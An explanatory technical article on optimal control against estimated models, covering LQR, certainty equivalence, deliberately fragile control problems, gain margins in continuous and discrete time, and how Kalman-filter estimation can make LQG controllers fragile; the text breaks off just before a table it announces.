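# Optimal decisions that depend on an exact model: how fragile problems are built and why the model's promises are too good

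## What does it mean to optimise a decision against a model?

Optimising a decision against a model means writing down a mathematical description of how a system responds to actions (the model), assigning a number to how bad each outcome is, and having a computer find the rule for acting that scores best under that description. Aerospace engineers developed the method in the 1950s to plot rocket trajectories, as Benjamin Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, recounts in the lecture post *At least it's an ethos?* (2026). The method also underlies reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with choosing actions. In practice the model is an estimate, so the computed rule is the best one for that estimate and is not guaranteed to work well in the real system.

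### The ingredients

Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, a machine learning textbook, introduce the parts of such a problem with a man called Bob, who eats Cheerios every morning. The state, x(t), is the amount of cereal in Bob's kitchen on day t. The action, u(t), is the amount he buys that day. The disturbance, w(t), is the amount he eats, which varies with his hunger. The dynamics carry one day's state into the next:

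x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) − w(t)

Suppose Bob dislikes trips to the shop and dislikes breakfasts without cereal even more. Putting a number on each dislike gives a cost. A policy, which control engineers call a controller, is a rule that turns what Bob has observed into an action, such as "buy two boxes whenever less than half a box is left". Because the action depends on how much cereal is left, the policy corrects for weeks when Bob eats more than usual, which a fixed shopping calendar could not do. This correction is called feedback, and it is why we optimise over policies instead of lists of actions drawn up in advance. Hardt and Recht admit that the example is cartoonish, but companies run large supply chains on similar models.

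The state has to contain everything about the present that matters for the next step, apart from noise, and for now we assume the policy can measure it exactly. The designer invents the cost. In *Maximum Principles*, Recht (2026) gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee without running over the dog. The cost is high at every moment without coffee, higher still if the dog dies, and zero once the coffee has arrived. Many other formulas would express the same goal, and engineers often pick one that makes the optimisation solvable.

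### The linear quadratic regulator

The most convenient choice, and the one behind most of the theory, combines linear dynamics with a quadratic cost. The state and the action become lists of numbers, and the model is

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t)

The matrix A describes how the system evolves without any action, and B describes how strongly each action affects each part of the state. The cost is the long-run average of xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where Q penalises deviations of the state from zero and R penalises acting. With a single actuator, R is one number, the control penalty ρ. This problem is called the linear quadratic regulator, or LQR.

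Its solution is very simple. The best policy multiplies the measured state by a fixed matrix, the gain K:

u(t) = −K x(t)

To find K, we solve the Riccati equation, an algebraic equation in A, B, Q and R that standard software handles easily. The solution is a matrix M, and xᵀMx is the total future cost of starting from state x if there is no noise. The gain is then K = (R + BᵀMB)⁻¹BᵀMA. M also gives the predicted average cost under the optimal policy, which is the sum of M's diagonal entries if the noise components are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. Noise raises the cost, but Recht (2018), in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, points out that it does not change which action is best.

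Substituting the policy into the model gives the closed loop, the system together with the policy acting on it:

x(t+1) = (A − BK) x(t) + w(t)

Whether disturbances die out now depends on the eigenvalues of A − BK. With a single state variable, this matrix is a number. If that number is 0.5, a disturbance of 8 shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1. If it is 1.1, the disturbance grows by 10% at every step. A negative number makes the state change sign at each step, but only the magnitude determines whether the disturbance shrinks or grows. Eigenvalues are the corresponding multipliers for a larger matrix, and the closed loop is stable when all of them have magnitude below 1. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) state in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* that a fixed gain achieves a finite LQR cost exactly when the closed loop is stable. The Riccati solution is guaranteed to provide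 such a gain when some stabilising gain exists and the cost penalises every nonzero state and action, though weaker conditions also suffice.

The guarantee concerns the A and B that went into the equation. Hardt and Recht compare a stable system to water heated on a stove, which always returns to room temperature, and an unstable one to a contagious pathogen. The difference is enormous in the real world because an unstable system amplifies small errors. But the equations are no harder to solve for an unstable system, so the difficulty of the computation doesn't show that small errors will be amplified.

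### From data to a deployed policy

Bob could estimate his appetite by keeping a diary. The engineering equivalent is a pipeline of four steps.

1. Feed varied, often random, actions into the system and record how the state responds.
2. Fit a model to the record. For a linear system this means choosing A and B to minimise the summed squared differences between x(t+1) and Ax(t) + Bu(t), which is ordinary least squares.
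3. Solve the control problem for the fitted A and B.
4. Run the resulting policy on the real system.

Step 3 ignores the error left over from step 2 and computes the policy as if the estimate were exactly right. This is known as certainty equivalence or, in Recht's term, nominal control. Hardt and Recht acknowledge that it amounts to "solving the wrong problem", but they also call it standard engineering practice because feedback can often compensate for errors in the model.

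Certainty equivalence originally had a stricter meaning. As Thomas Sargent and a co-author describe it, the economists Herbert Simon and Henri Theil proved that, with linear dynamics and a quadratic objective, a planner can find the optimal decision by optimising under perfect foresight and then replacing the unknown future values with forecasts. Similarly, in control theory, when a policy cannot measure the state directly, applying the LQR gain to the best available estimate of the state is exactly optimal under linear dynamics, quadratic cost and Gaussian noise. Outside such settings it generally is not, and *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems* (Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) derives limits on how far it can fall short of the optimum. All of these results assume that the dynamics are known, so they do not justify replacing the true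 A and B with estimates, as the pipeline does.

Engineers do it anyway, often successfully. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes a controller that cools a large commercial data centre by adjusting fan speeds and water valves. With little or no prior knowledge, it learned a linear model of temperature and airflow from random but safe exploration. It then used the model for model predictive control, which means planning a short way ahead, carrying out the first action and planning again. *Policy Optimization with Differentiable MPC* (2026) offers certainty equivalence as a variant of its more elaborate algorithm because fixing the model to the current best estimate leaves fewer quantities to tune, although it also leaves less freedom to improve performance.

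Two simulations by Recht show how much the results of optimising against a fitted model can vary. In the first, a force moves a unit mass along a line, and the state is the mass's position and velocity. Ten recorded time steps were enough to estimate the model to three digits, and the resulting policy was indistinguishable from the optimal one. Direct policy search methods, which fit no model, needed many times as much data. The second, which Recht calls a "very fake datacenter model" in the blog post *Coarse-ID Control* (2018), has three racks that each warm by 1 per cent per step and leak a little heat to their neighbours. The objective penalises cooling a thousand times more heavily than temperature. Certainty equivalence, which treats the fitted model as exact, often produced policies that failed to stabilise this system. Each rack's true multiplier is 1.01, so a modest estimation error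 can put the estimate below 1. The fitted model then describes a rack that cools by itself, and because cooling is penalised so heavily, the computed policy does little to cool it. Recht adds that certainty equivalence seems to work well in industry, and that explaining when it can be relied on to stabilise a system was an open problem.

### Two ways to fall short

Judging a policy from this pipeline takes three numbers. In the notation of Mania and colleagues, J(A, B, K) is the average cost of running gain K on the system (A, B). Let Â and B̂ be the fitted matrices, K̂ the gain computed from them, and K* the best gain for the true system.

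- Promised cost is J(Â, B̂, K̂), the model's forecast for the chosen policy.
- Delivered cost is J(A, B, K̂), what that policy incurs in the real system.
- Best achievable cost is J(A, B, K*).

Excess cost is the delivered cost minus the best achievable cost. Learning theorists usually study this quantity. In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (2026), for instance, Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues study how fast it can shrink as data accumulates. Disappointment is the delivered cost minus the promised cost. The word comes from research on data-driven optimisation, where *From Data to Decisions* (2017) uses it for the probability that the actual cost exceeds the predicted one. Here it means the size of the difference. In robotics, *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes a similar distinction between an "optimality gap" and a "simulation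 optimization bias".

A line of arithmetic connects the two:

disappointment = excess cost + (best achievable cost − promised cost)

Excess cost can never be negative. The term in brackets can have either sign, so neither failure implies the other.

Suppose an LQR model has the right dynamics but assumes noise of variance 1 when the true variance is 4. The noise variance does not affect the choice of action in LQR, so the computed policy is exactly optimal and has zero excess cost. The disappointment is still large, because the actual cost is four times the predicted cost. A simulator can likewise predict poorly and still yield the best policy. *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (2025) defines a simulator as optimal when the best policy inside it is also the best policy in reality, and proposes tuning simulators towards that goal even if their predictions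 become less realistic.

Bob can also illustrate the opposite case. He correctly believes that his usual shop is 20 minutes away, but he thinks a second shop is 25 minutes away when it is only 10. He goes to the usual shop and wastes 10 minutes every time, yet he is never disappointed, because the trip takes 20 minutes as forecast. This failure is harder to notice because comparing forecasts with results will never expose it, and Bob would have to try the other shop to discover his mistake.

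A small excess cost also does not mean that a policy is good. Hardt and Recht warn that the optimal policy it is compared with may itself be poor.

### A case where small errors are cheap

The three costs are easy to compute in a system with one state variable:

x(t+1) = 2x(t) + b u(t) + w(t)

The noise has variance 1, the cost is the average of x², and actions carry no penalty (ρ = 0). Without control, the state doubles at every step. The best policy cancels this doubling, so an engineer who assumes that the actuator has strength b̂ will set u = −(2/b̂)x. In the model, only the latest noise survives each step, so the predicted cost is 1. The Riccati equation reduces to M = 1 + 4M − 4M, which also gives M = 1. The best achievable cost in the real system is also 1, whatever the value of b, because no policy can cancel noise that has not yet arrived.

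Now let the true strength differ from the assumed one, and call b/b̂ the gain ratio α. The closed loop becomes

x(t+1) = 2(1 − α) x(t) + w(t)

If the multiplier 2(1 − α) has magnitude below 1, the variance of the state settles in the long run to a constant v that satisfies v = 4(1 − α)²v + 1. Solving for v gives the delivered cost, 1/(1 − 4(1 − α)²).

| Gain ratio α | Closed-loop multiplier | Promised cost | Delivered cost |
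|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | −0.2 | 1 | 1.04 |
| 1.2 | −0.4 | 1 | 1.19 |
| 1.3 | −0.6 | 1 | 1.56 |
| 1.4 | −0.8 | 1 | 2.78 |
| 1.49 | −0.98 | 1 | 25.3 |
| 1.5 | −1 | 1 | unbounded |

The promised cost and the best achievable cost are both 1 throughout, so excess cost and disappointment happen to be equal here. An actuator 10 per cent stronger than assumed adds 4 per cent to the cost, while an error of 1 per cent adds 0.04 per cent. The excess cost grows with the square of the error near α = 1, as Mania and colleagues prove for LQR in general once the error is small enough. These increases are small because the policy uses feedback. At α = 1.1 each correction overshoots and leaves a fifth of the old state with its sign reversed, but the policy then measures what is left and corrects again.

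At α = 1.5 each correction overshoots by the full size of the state. Old disturbances change sign at every step without shrinking, new ones add to them, and the variance rises by 1 per step. Above 1.5 the state grows exponentially. When the actuators are too weak, the variance grows in the same way at α = 0.5, and the state grows exponentially below that. An engineer who had tested errors of up to 10 per cent would have seen little cause for concern. The forecast gives no warning either, since it is 1 in every row of the table.

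How much error the policy tolerates depends on the problem. If the uncontrolled state grows by a factor a at each step instead of 2, the same policy multiplies it by a(1 − α), and the closed loop stops being stable once the actuator estimate is off by a fraction 1/a. That is an error of 10 per cent for a = 10 and 1 per cent for a = 100. With a suitable cost function, the closed loop can become unstable at a value of α very close to 1 even if the system, left alone, comes to rest within two steps.

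## How can a two-variable control problem be built so that a tiny model error destabilises it?

Hardt and Recht build their fragile example from a shift register, a memory with two slots. At each step the action goes into the second slot, and whatever the second slot held moves to the first:

x1(t+1) = x2(t) + w1(t)

x2(t+1) = u(t) + w2(t)

In matrix form, A = [[0, 1], [0, 0]] and B = (0, 1). Both eigenvalues of A are zero, so without noise or control both slots of the register reach zero within two steps. The cost is (x1 − x2)², which penalises any difference between the slots, and actions carry no penalty (ρ = 0).

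Suppose a café orders bread every day and wants each delivery to match the one before. Let x2 be today's delivery and x1 yesterday's, both measured relative to the usual amount. Then u is tomorrow's order, w2 is the baker's random error and w1 is a slip in the café's records.

### The best policy and what it leaves behind

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the difference that the café will face tomorrow:

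x1(t+1) − x2(t+1) = x2(t) − u(t) + w1(t) − w2(t)

(The book mistakenly prints a plus sign on the left. Its cost matrix and policy are both for the difference.) Setting u = x2 removes everything except the noise, so the café should order whatever arrived today. If the two noises are independent with variance 1, the remaining cost is 2 per step, and no policy can do better. The Riccati equation gives the same policy and cost. Its solution is M = [[1, −1], [−1, 1]], which gives K = (0, −1), and the diagonal of M sums to 2.

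Substituting u = x2 into the model gives the closed-loop matrix [[0, 1], [0, 1]], with eigenvalues 0 and 1. The eigenvalue of 1 corresponds to states in which both slots hold the same number. Such a state has zero cost, so the policy never corrects it. Every random error by the baker carries over into every later order. The variance of x2 therefore grows by 1 per step, while the cost stays at 2. Strictly speaking, this closed loop is not stable even when the model is perfect.

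Now let the true actuator be α times as strong as the model assumes. For the café, α = 1.05 means a baker who overdoes every change by 5 per cent: if the café asks for 100 loaves more than usual, it gets 105 more. The closed loop becomes

x1(t+1) = x2(t) + w1(t)

x2(t+1) = α x2(t) + w2(t)

The eigenvalues are 0 and α, so the system is unstable for every α above 1. The café then orders 105, gets 110, and so on.

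The delivered cost is 2 + (1 − α)² Var(x2). For α between 0 and 1, the variance settles at 1/(1 − α²), so the cost is 2 + (1 − α)/(1 + α), or about 2.05 at α = 0.9. For α above 1, the variance after t steps from a zero start is (α²ᵗ − 1)/(α² − 1), which grows exponentially. The table gives the expected cost on the next step.

| Gain ratio α | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps | After 500 steps |
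|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.05 | 2.05 | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.01 | 2.00 | 2.01 | 2.03 | 106 |
| 1.05 | 2.04 | 5.18 | 424 | 4 × 10¹⁹ |

The promised cost is 2 in every cell. It is also the best achievable cost, because someone who knew α could order x2/α. Excess cost and disappointment are therefore equal again. A short trial would hardly reveal the problem, because with an actuator 1 per cent too strong, the cost is still within 2 per cent of the promised cost after 100 steps.

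If the café does nothing and places its usual order every day (u = 0), the cost is 3 per step, whatever the value of α. The optimal policy thus saves at most 1 per step and risks an unbounded loss. At α = 1.05, its cost exceeds that of doing nothing after 39 steps.

Hardt and Recht stress that the noise is not responsible for any of this. The fragility comes from the structure of the cost.

### A recipe for more examples

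Hardt and Recht also explain how to build other fragile problems:

1. For a given A and B, choose a gain K such that A − BK has an eigenvalue of magnitude 1.
2. Find a vector v such that K = vᵀA/(vᵀB).
3. Use the cost matrix Q = vvᵀ, with no control penalty.

With this Q the cost is simply y², where y = vᵀx is a weighted sum of the state variables. Call y the penalised output. Its next value is

y(t+1) = vᵀA x(t) + vᵀB u(t) + vᵀw(t)

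The action u = −(vᵀA/vᵀB) x cancels the first term and leaves only fresh noise, so K is optimal for the same reason as in the shift register. In this recipe, we first choose a gain for its bad properties, then work backwards to a cost that makes that gain optimal.

The recipe also implicitly requires A − BK to have an eigenvalue of 0, because rearranging step 2 gives vᵀ(A − BK) = 0. With two state variables and one actuator, this and the eigenvalue of magnitude 1 fix both eigenvalues. If the system is controllable, meaning that actions can steer it to any state, we can choose K to put the eigenvalues wherever we like, so a suitable K exists.

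The second example uses a mass moving along a line, with position x1 and velocity x2. The matrices are A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] and B = (0, 1), and v = (1, 1/2). Then vᵀB = 1/2 and vᵀA = (1, 3/2), so K = (2, 3). The closed-loop matrix is [[1, 1], [−2, −2]], with eigenvalues 0 and −1. An eigenvector for −1 is (1/2, −1), and a state that starts there changes sign at every step without shrinking. This oscillation adds no penalty because its penalised output is vᵀx = 1/2 − 1/2 = 0.

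A gain error does more damage here than in the shift register. With gain ratio α, the eigenvalues solve z² + (3α − 2)z + (1 − α) = 0. The closed loop is stable for α between 0 and 1 and unstable for α above 1. At α = 1.01 the oscillation grows by 4 per cent per step, compared with 1 per cent for the shift register's error. At α = 1.05 the figures are 19 and 5 per cent.

The dynamics alone do not make the problem fragile, as Recht's simulation of a mass on a line suggested. If we keep the same A and B but penalise only the position, still with no penalty on actions, the best gain is K = (1, 2). Both closed-loop eigenvalues are then 0, and the system stays stable until the actuator is a third stronger than assumed. Adding half the velocity to the penalised output reduces that tolerance to zero.

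### Why the recipe works

A transfer function gives a quick way to recognise such costs. Suppose the action follows the pattern u(t) = zᵗ for some number z. In a linear system, every state variable can then follow the same pattern, scaled by some factor. The transfer function from the action to the penalised output is the factor for y, written as a function of z. In the shift register, x2 is the action delayed by one step, which is a factor of 1/z, and x1 is the action delayed by two steps, which is 1/z². So the transfer function is

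1/z² − 1/z = (1 − z)/z²

A value of z that makes this expression zero is called a zero of the transfer function. The only one here is z = 1, which corresponds to a constant action. A constant action puts the same number in both slots, so the penalised output is 0 however large the number is. In general, a zero describes a way for the system to move without penalty.

The optimal policy in these problems holds the penalised output at 0, apart from fresh noise. Only the free motions can survive, so the closed-loop eigenvalues sit at the zeros, with one left over at 0. If a zero has magnitude 0.5, the free motion halves at each step and is harmless. If it has magnitude 1, the free motion persists forever, and a small model error that pushes the eigenvalue's magnitude above 1 makes the motion grow. The recipe therefore puts a zero exactly on the unit circle, the set of complex numbers with magnitude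 1.

For the mass on a line, the transfer function from the input is 1/(z − 1) for x2 and 1/(z − 1)² for x1. The penalised output x1 + x2/2 therefore has the transfer function (z + 1)/(2(z − 1)²), whose zero at −1 matches the eigenvalue found above.

The same transfer function also arises in models that weren't designed to be fragile. In the model above, a force changes the velocity in the current step and the position only in the next. If a motor instead holds the force constant for the whole step, the position changes within that step too, and B becomes (1/2, 1). *Discrete-time Linear Quadratic Optimal Control*, a set of lecture slides by Chen and Tomizuka, uses this model as its standard example and penalises only the position and the control. The transfer function from force to position is again (z + 1)/(2(z − 1)²). Without the control penalty, the optimal gain would be K = (2, 2), the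 eigenvalues would be 0 and −1, and any α above 1 would make the system unstable. The eigenvalue at −1 corresponds to a mass that swings back and forth between measurements but is at position zero at every measurement.

What if a zero lies outside the circle? Take the shift register again, but with the cost (2x1 − x2)², which moves the zero to z = 2. Cancelling the output now requires u = 2x2. The output then consists only of noise and costs 5 per step, while x2 doubles at every step. The Riccati equation does have a solution corresponding to this policy, but standard software looks for a different one, the solution that keeps the closed loop stable. Among policies of the form u = kx2 with k between −1 and 1, the average cost is

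5 + (2 − k)²/(1 − k²)

which is smallest at k = 1/2, where it equals 8. The closed-loop eigenvalue is 1/2, the reciprocal of the zero.

This policy is quite robust, since it stays stable until the actuator is twice as strong as assumed. A zero far outside the unit circle raises the lowest achievable cost, here from 5 to 8, but does not make the policy fragile to this kind of error. A zero at 1.01 does make it fragile, because the eigenvalue moves to 1/1.01 and a 1 per cent error is then enough to push it onto the circle. The fragility depends on how close the zero is to the circle, whether inside or outside it.

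### Adding a control penalty

One could object that any sensible engineer would penalise control actions. A control weight ρ adds a penalty of ρu² when the café departs from its usual order by u, so large deviations are penalised even when they repeat perfectly.

To find the new policy, ignore the noise, which does not affect the choice of action, and suppose that all costs still open to influence add up to p·x2². Choosing u costs ρu² now, (x2 − u)² at the next step and pu² after that. Minimising the sum of the three gives

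u = βx2, with β = 1/(1 + ρ + p)

The minimum is (1 − β)x2², so p must equal 1 − β. Combining the two equations gives p² + ρp − ρ = 0, and we take the positive solution. The closed-loop eigenvalue is now αβ instead of α, so the system is stable as long as α is below 1/β.

| Control penalty ρ | β | Tolerated excess strength of the actuator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 162% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 37% |
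| 0.01 | 0.905 | 10.5% |
| 0.0001 | 0.990 | 1.0% |

For small ρ, the tolerated error is about √ρ. If β = 1 − q, with q small, repeating the deliveries imperfectly adds about q/2 to the cost of the differences. The variance of x2 is about 1/(2q), so the control penalty adds about ρ/(2q). The sum of these two terms is smallest when q = √ρ. Making the tolerance ten times larger therefore requires a penalty a hundred times larger.

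As the table shows, β lies between 1/2 and 1 only for ρ below 1/2, and it approaches 0 as the penalty grows. Hardt and Recht state that the range holds for any positive penalty. They are right that the penalty improves stability but worsens performance on the original objective. They also point out that adding a small multiple ε of the identity matrix to Q, which penalises the size of the state itself, again gives a policy proportional to x2. The tolerated error is then about the square root of 2ε, or 15 per cent for ε = 0.01.

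So a small positive penalty, rather than one of exactly zero, is enough to make the problem as fragile as required. The resulting closed loop is stable as long as the model is right.

### The guarantee in continuous time

These examples may surprise readers who know LQR from a control course, where it has a reputation for robustness. That reputation comes from results in continuous time, where the model is a differential equation, dx/dt = Ax + Bu, and the policy acts at every instant. *Gain and phase margin for multiloop LQG regulators* (Safonov and Athans, 1977) showed that LQR policies in this setting withstand large errors in the dynamics, even with several actuators. Doyle's *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators* describes their work as extending a guarantee already well known for a single actuator.

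With one actuator, the closed loop is stable for every gain ratio above 1/2. It also has a phase margin of at least 60 degrees, so it can withstand delays that shift an oscillation by up to a sixth of its cycle.

The proof is geometric. If we cut the feedback loop at the actuator and feed in an oscillation of frequency ω, the policy sends back an oscillation whose size and phase may differ. The loop gain L(iω) is the complex number that describes this change, with a minus sign by convention. If the actuator is α times as strong as assumed, the system can only pass from stable to unstable when 1 + αL(iω) = 0, or L(iω) = −1/α, at some frequency.

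*Guaranteed gain and phase margins for LQR* derives the guarantee from an identity due to Rudolf Kalman. For a cost with penalised output y, it reads

|1 + L(iω)|² = 1 + |G(iω)|²/ρ

where G is the transfer function from the action to y. The right side is never below 1, so L(iω) always stays at least a distance of 1 from the point −1. This rules out every real number between −2 and 0. But −1/α lies in that range for every α above 1/2, so none of these gain ratios can bring the system to the edge of instability. The phase margin follows from the same picture: a number of magnitude 1 that is at least 1 away from −1 must differ from it in angle by at least 60 degrees.

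According to MIT's lecture notes *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026), the guarantee holds if Q and R have only positive eigenvalues and the cost contains no products of states and actions. The notes use the guarantee to improve a design for a model of a magnetic levitation rig, where tripling an LQR gain gives a phase margin slightly above 80 degrees. By contrast, tripling the gain of the shift register's optimal policy would make x2 triple at every step.

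Even in continuous time, the guarantee covers only errors in the strength and delay of the actuator, not arbitrary errors in A. In *A revisit to the gain and phase margins of linear quadratic regulators*, Zhang and Fu (1996) give examples in which LQR tolerates very little variation in the gain or phase of the system being controlled, and warn against overinterpreting the standard margins.

### Why discrete time has no such guarantee

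An actuator that is too strong has different effects in continuous and discrete time. In a continuous-time system with one state variable, a stronger correction just brings the state back to zero faster, because the correction shrinks along with the state. In discrete time, the policy holds each action for a whole step, so a correction that is too strong overshoots zero. This is why the one-variable example of the previous section, whose state doubles at every step, became unstable at α = 1.5.

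The same difference shows up in Kalman's identity. Its discrete-time version is

|1 + L(z)|² = (ρ + |G(z)|²)/(ρ + BᵀMB)

for z on the unit circle, where M is again the Riccati solution. The new term BᵀMB is the future cost of the jump in the state that one unit of action produces. In continuous time an action lasts only an instant, so the jump is infinitely small and the term drops out. In discrete time it remains, and L only has to stay a distance

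a = √(ρ/(ρ + BᵀMB))

away from −1. Repeating the geometric argument with a circle of radius a guarantees stability for gain ratios between 1/(1 + a) and 1/(1 − a), the range that Chen and Tomizuka give. If ρ is large compared with BᵀMB, a is close to 1 and the range is almost the continuous-time one. As ρ goes to 0 with BᵀMB staying positive, so does a, and the range shrinks to the single point α = 1.

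A policy can be robust even when its guarantee vanishes. The one-variable example has ρ = 0, so its guaranteed range is just α = 1, yet it is stable from 0.5 to 1.5. How close the guaranteed range is to the true one depends on the zeros of the transfer function G. L comes within the minimum distance a of the point −1 only where G(z) = 0, which requires a zero on the circle. The shift register has one, at z = 1. In that example a equals p, so 1/(1 − a) equals 1/β, the value at which the system becomes unstable. The general upper limit of 1/(1 − a) therefore can't be improved.

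Lee and colleagues use another fully observed example to show that no single margin holds for all discrete-time LQR problems. Their system has A = [[2, 1], [0, 2]] and B = (0, 1), and the cost is (x1 + x2)² plus a control penalty ρ (σ in their notation). Unlike the shift register, this system is unstable without control. The transfer function from the action to x1 + x2 is (z − 1)/(z − 2)², which has a zero at 1, so the analysis above applies directly.

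They write the gain ratio as 1 + m and state that the closed loop is unstable for m ≥ 1 + 2√ρ. Taken literally, this would put the threshold at a gain ratio above 2, which contradicts their conclusion that the upper margin is less than 2√ρ. Solving the Riccati equation supports the conclusion. The loop becomes unstable at a gain ratio of 1/(1 − a), which is about 1 + √ρ for small ρ. The threshold is 1.099 for ρ = 0.01 and 1.010 for ρ = 0.0001.

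The tolerance is also lopsided. With ρ = 0.01, the same policy stays stable if the actuator is up to about 24 per cent weaker than assumed, but only up to 10 per cent stronger. An engineer who tested only weak actuators would overestimate how safe the policy is.

This example does not show that discrete-time LQR is fragile in general. Shaked (1986), in *Guaranteed stability margins for the discrete-time linear quadratic optimal regulator*, derived margins that depend on the matrices of the particular problem, so a designer can calculate them before deployment. Sampling faster also helps, because the margins of sampled systems approach the continuous-time ones as the sampling rate increases, as Postlethwaite (2000) notes in *Re: question about robustness of LQR controllers*, an emailed reply to an engineer. Faster sampling does not help the shift register, which is not the sampled version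 of any differential equation of the form above. Such an equation never erases its initial state completely in finite time, but the register does so in two steps.

*Disc margins of the discrete-time LQR and its application to consensus problem* (2012) proves that a low-gain policy can make the margin as large as desired for any system that bounded actions can bring to rest from every starting state. The shift register is such a system, and its tolerance grows without limit as ρ increases. The result does not cover the one-variable system that doubles at every step, which a policy u = −kx keeps stable only if αbk lies between 1 and 3, where b is the assumed strength of the actuator. The largest tolerable gain ratio is therefore three times the smallest, whatever value of k the designer picks.

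All the policies in this section use exact measurements of the state. When a policy uses an estimate of the state from noisy measurements instead, even the continuous-time guarantee no longer holds, as Doyle showed with a system of only two state variables.

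## Why can a better sensor make the optimal controller more fragile?

In most applications the policy cannot measure the whole state. A sensor may report where a mass is but not how fast it is moving, and its readings contain noise. We write the measurement as

y(t) = C x(t) + v(t)

where C picks out what the sensor responds to and v is the measurement error, with standard deviation σ. With Gaussian noise, the LQR problem then becomes the linear quadratic Gaussian problem, or LQG.

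### The Kalman filter

The optimal policy for LQG first estimates the state. The Kalman filter keeps a running estimate x̂ and updates it at every step:

x̂(t+1) = A x̂(t) + B u(t) + L (y(t) − C x̂(t))

The first two terms use the model to carry the old estimate forward. The bracketed term is the surprise, the difference between the reading and what the old estimate implied. The filter gain L determines how far a surprise moves the estimate.

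Suppose Bob weighs his cereal every morning on a kitchen scale, and his appetite has variance 1. If the scale's error has a standard deviation of 10, the best L is 0.10, so Bob should mostly ignore the scale. The best L rises to 0.62 if the standard deviation is 1, and to 1 if the scale is perfect, so Bob should make larger corrections when his scale is better.

Hardt and Recht point out that finding L is equivalent to solving an LQR problem. The Riccati equation is the same, with Aᵀ and Cᵀ in place of A and B, the covariance of the disturbance in place of Q, and the sensor noise variance σ² in place of the control penalty ρ. Some LQR problems become fragile as ρ approaches 0, so we should expect some filters to approach the edge of stability as σ approaches 0.

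The optimal policy then applies the ordinary LQR gain to the estimate, u = −K x̂, which is the certainty equivalence result mentioned earlier. Control engineers call this the separation principle because they can design the filter without considering the cost function and the controller without considering the sensor, although both designs still rely on the same model.

### What a gain error does to the combination

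Let e = x − x̂ be the estimation error, and let the true actuator again be α times as strong as the model assumes. Substituting the policy into the system and the filter gives

x̂(t+1) = (A − BK) x̂(t) + LC e(t) + L v(t)

e(t+1) = (1 − α)BK x̂(t) + (A − LC) e(t) + w(t) − L v(t)

so the matrix for the pair (x̂, e) is

[[A − BK, LC], [(1 − α)BK, A − LC]]

With a perfect model, the lower left block is zero. The estimation error then evolves independently of the estimate, and the eigenvalues of the whole matrix are those of A − BK together with those of A − LC. If the controller and the filter are both stable, so is the combination. A gain error makes that block nonzero. The estimate and the error then affect each other, creating a feedback loop that neither the controller nor the filter was designed to handle.

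Hardt and Recht illustrate this fragility with the matrix [[0.9, 1], [t, 0.8]]. At t = 0 its eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.8, so it is stable. But an eigenvalue reaches 1 when t = (1 − 0.9)(1 − 0.8) = 0.02, and any larger t makes the matrix unstable. (The book has "greater than zero" where it should have "greater than one".) The threshold is the product of the diagonal entries' distances from 1, so it can be much smaller than either distance. If both entries were 0.99, an eigenvalue would reach 1 at t = 0.0001.

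The same multiplication happens in an LQG problem that Lee and colleagues study. They take the system with A = [[2, 1], [0, 2]] from the previous section, measure only its first state variable, and let the disturbance affect both variables equally. A small number r is both the control penalty and the variance of the sensor noise. The controller and the filter then each have an eigenvalue near 1 − √r. At r = 0.01, the policy tolerates an actuator 10 per cent too strong if it is given the exact state. If it is given the filter's estimate instead, an excess of 0.1 per cent makes the loop unstable, as the characteristic polynomial shows.

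Small gain errors that leave the loop stable also increase the cost more as r shrinks. Lee and colleagues find that the excess cost of a given small error grows like 1/√r with exact measurements and like 1/r^1.5 with the filter. Reducing r by a factor of 100 therefore multiplies the excess cost by 10 in the first case and by 1,000 in the second, while the best achievable cost approaches a constant. They find the same 1/r^1.5 growth in a variant that is stable without any control, so the original system's instability is not the cause.

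### A mass with a position sensor

That example reduces the control penalty and the sensor noise together. Hardt and Recht give one in which the sensor alone causes the fragility. It uses the mass on a line, with A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] and B = (0, 1), and a sensor that measures only position, so C = (1, 0). The disturbance adds η to the position and 2η to the velocity, where η is a random shock with variance 1.

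Suppose first that the sensor is perfect and that the estimate was exact before a shock. If the next reading differs from its predicted value by η, the velocity estimate must be off by 2η. By the following step, the extra velocity has moved the mass a further 2η, so the estimate needs a correction of 3η in position and 2η in velocity. The filter gain is therefore L = (3, 2).

This gives A − LC = [[−2, 1], [−2, 1]], with eigenvalues 0 and −1. An error in the direction of the shocks, (1, 2), disappears in one step. An error of (1, 1) becomes (−1, −1), then (1, 1) again, and never shrinks. The filter lets this error persist because no shock in the model produces it, just as the fragile controller K = (2, 3) from the previous section let the mass oscillate forever because the oscillation carried no penalty.

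To see what a gain error does, let p(z) be the characteristic polynomial of the four-by-four matrix above. For large negative z it is positive. If it is negative at z = −1, it must cross zero somewhere to the left of −1, which means that the closed loop has an eigenvalue below −1. For a controller K = (k1, k2), the value is

p(−1) = 4(k1 + k2)(1 − α)

A gain K stabilises this system with exact measurements only if k2 > k1 > 0, so k1 + k2 is positive and p(−1) is negative for every α above 1. The loop is therefore unstable if the actuator is even slightly stronger than modelled, whatever the cost function.

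This includes the gain K = (1, 2) from the previous section, which tolerated an actuator up to a third too strong when the policy measured both position and velocity. With an exact measurement of position alone, it tolerates no excess.

Sensor noise helps. For small σ, the filter eigenvalue at −1 moves to about −1 + 4σ, so errors in the direction (1, 1) slowly die out. At α = 1, p(−1) is the product of a filter term, about 4σ, and a controller term, 4 − 2k2 + k1. Adding the effect of the gain error and setting the total to zero gives the tolerated excess strength:

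α − 1 ≈ σ(4 − 2k2 + k1)/(k1 + k2)

For K = (1, 2) this is σ/3, so making the sensor ten times better cuts the tolerance to a tenth. The table gives this gain's full stable range and its promised cost, the average squared position under a perfect model.

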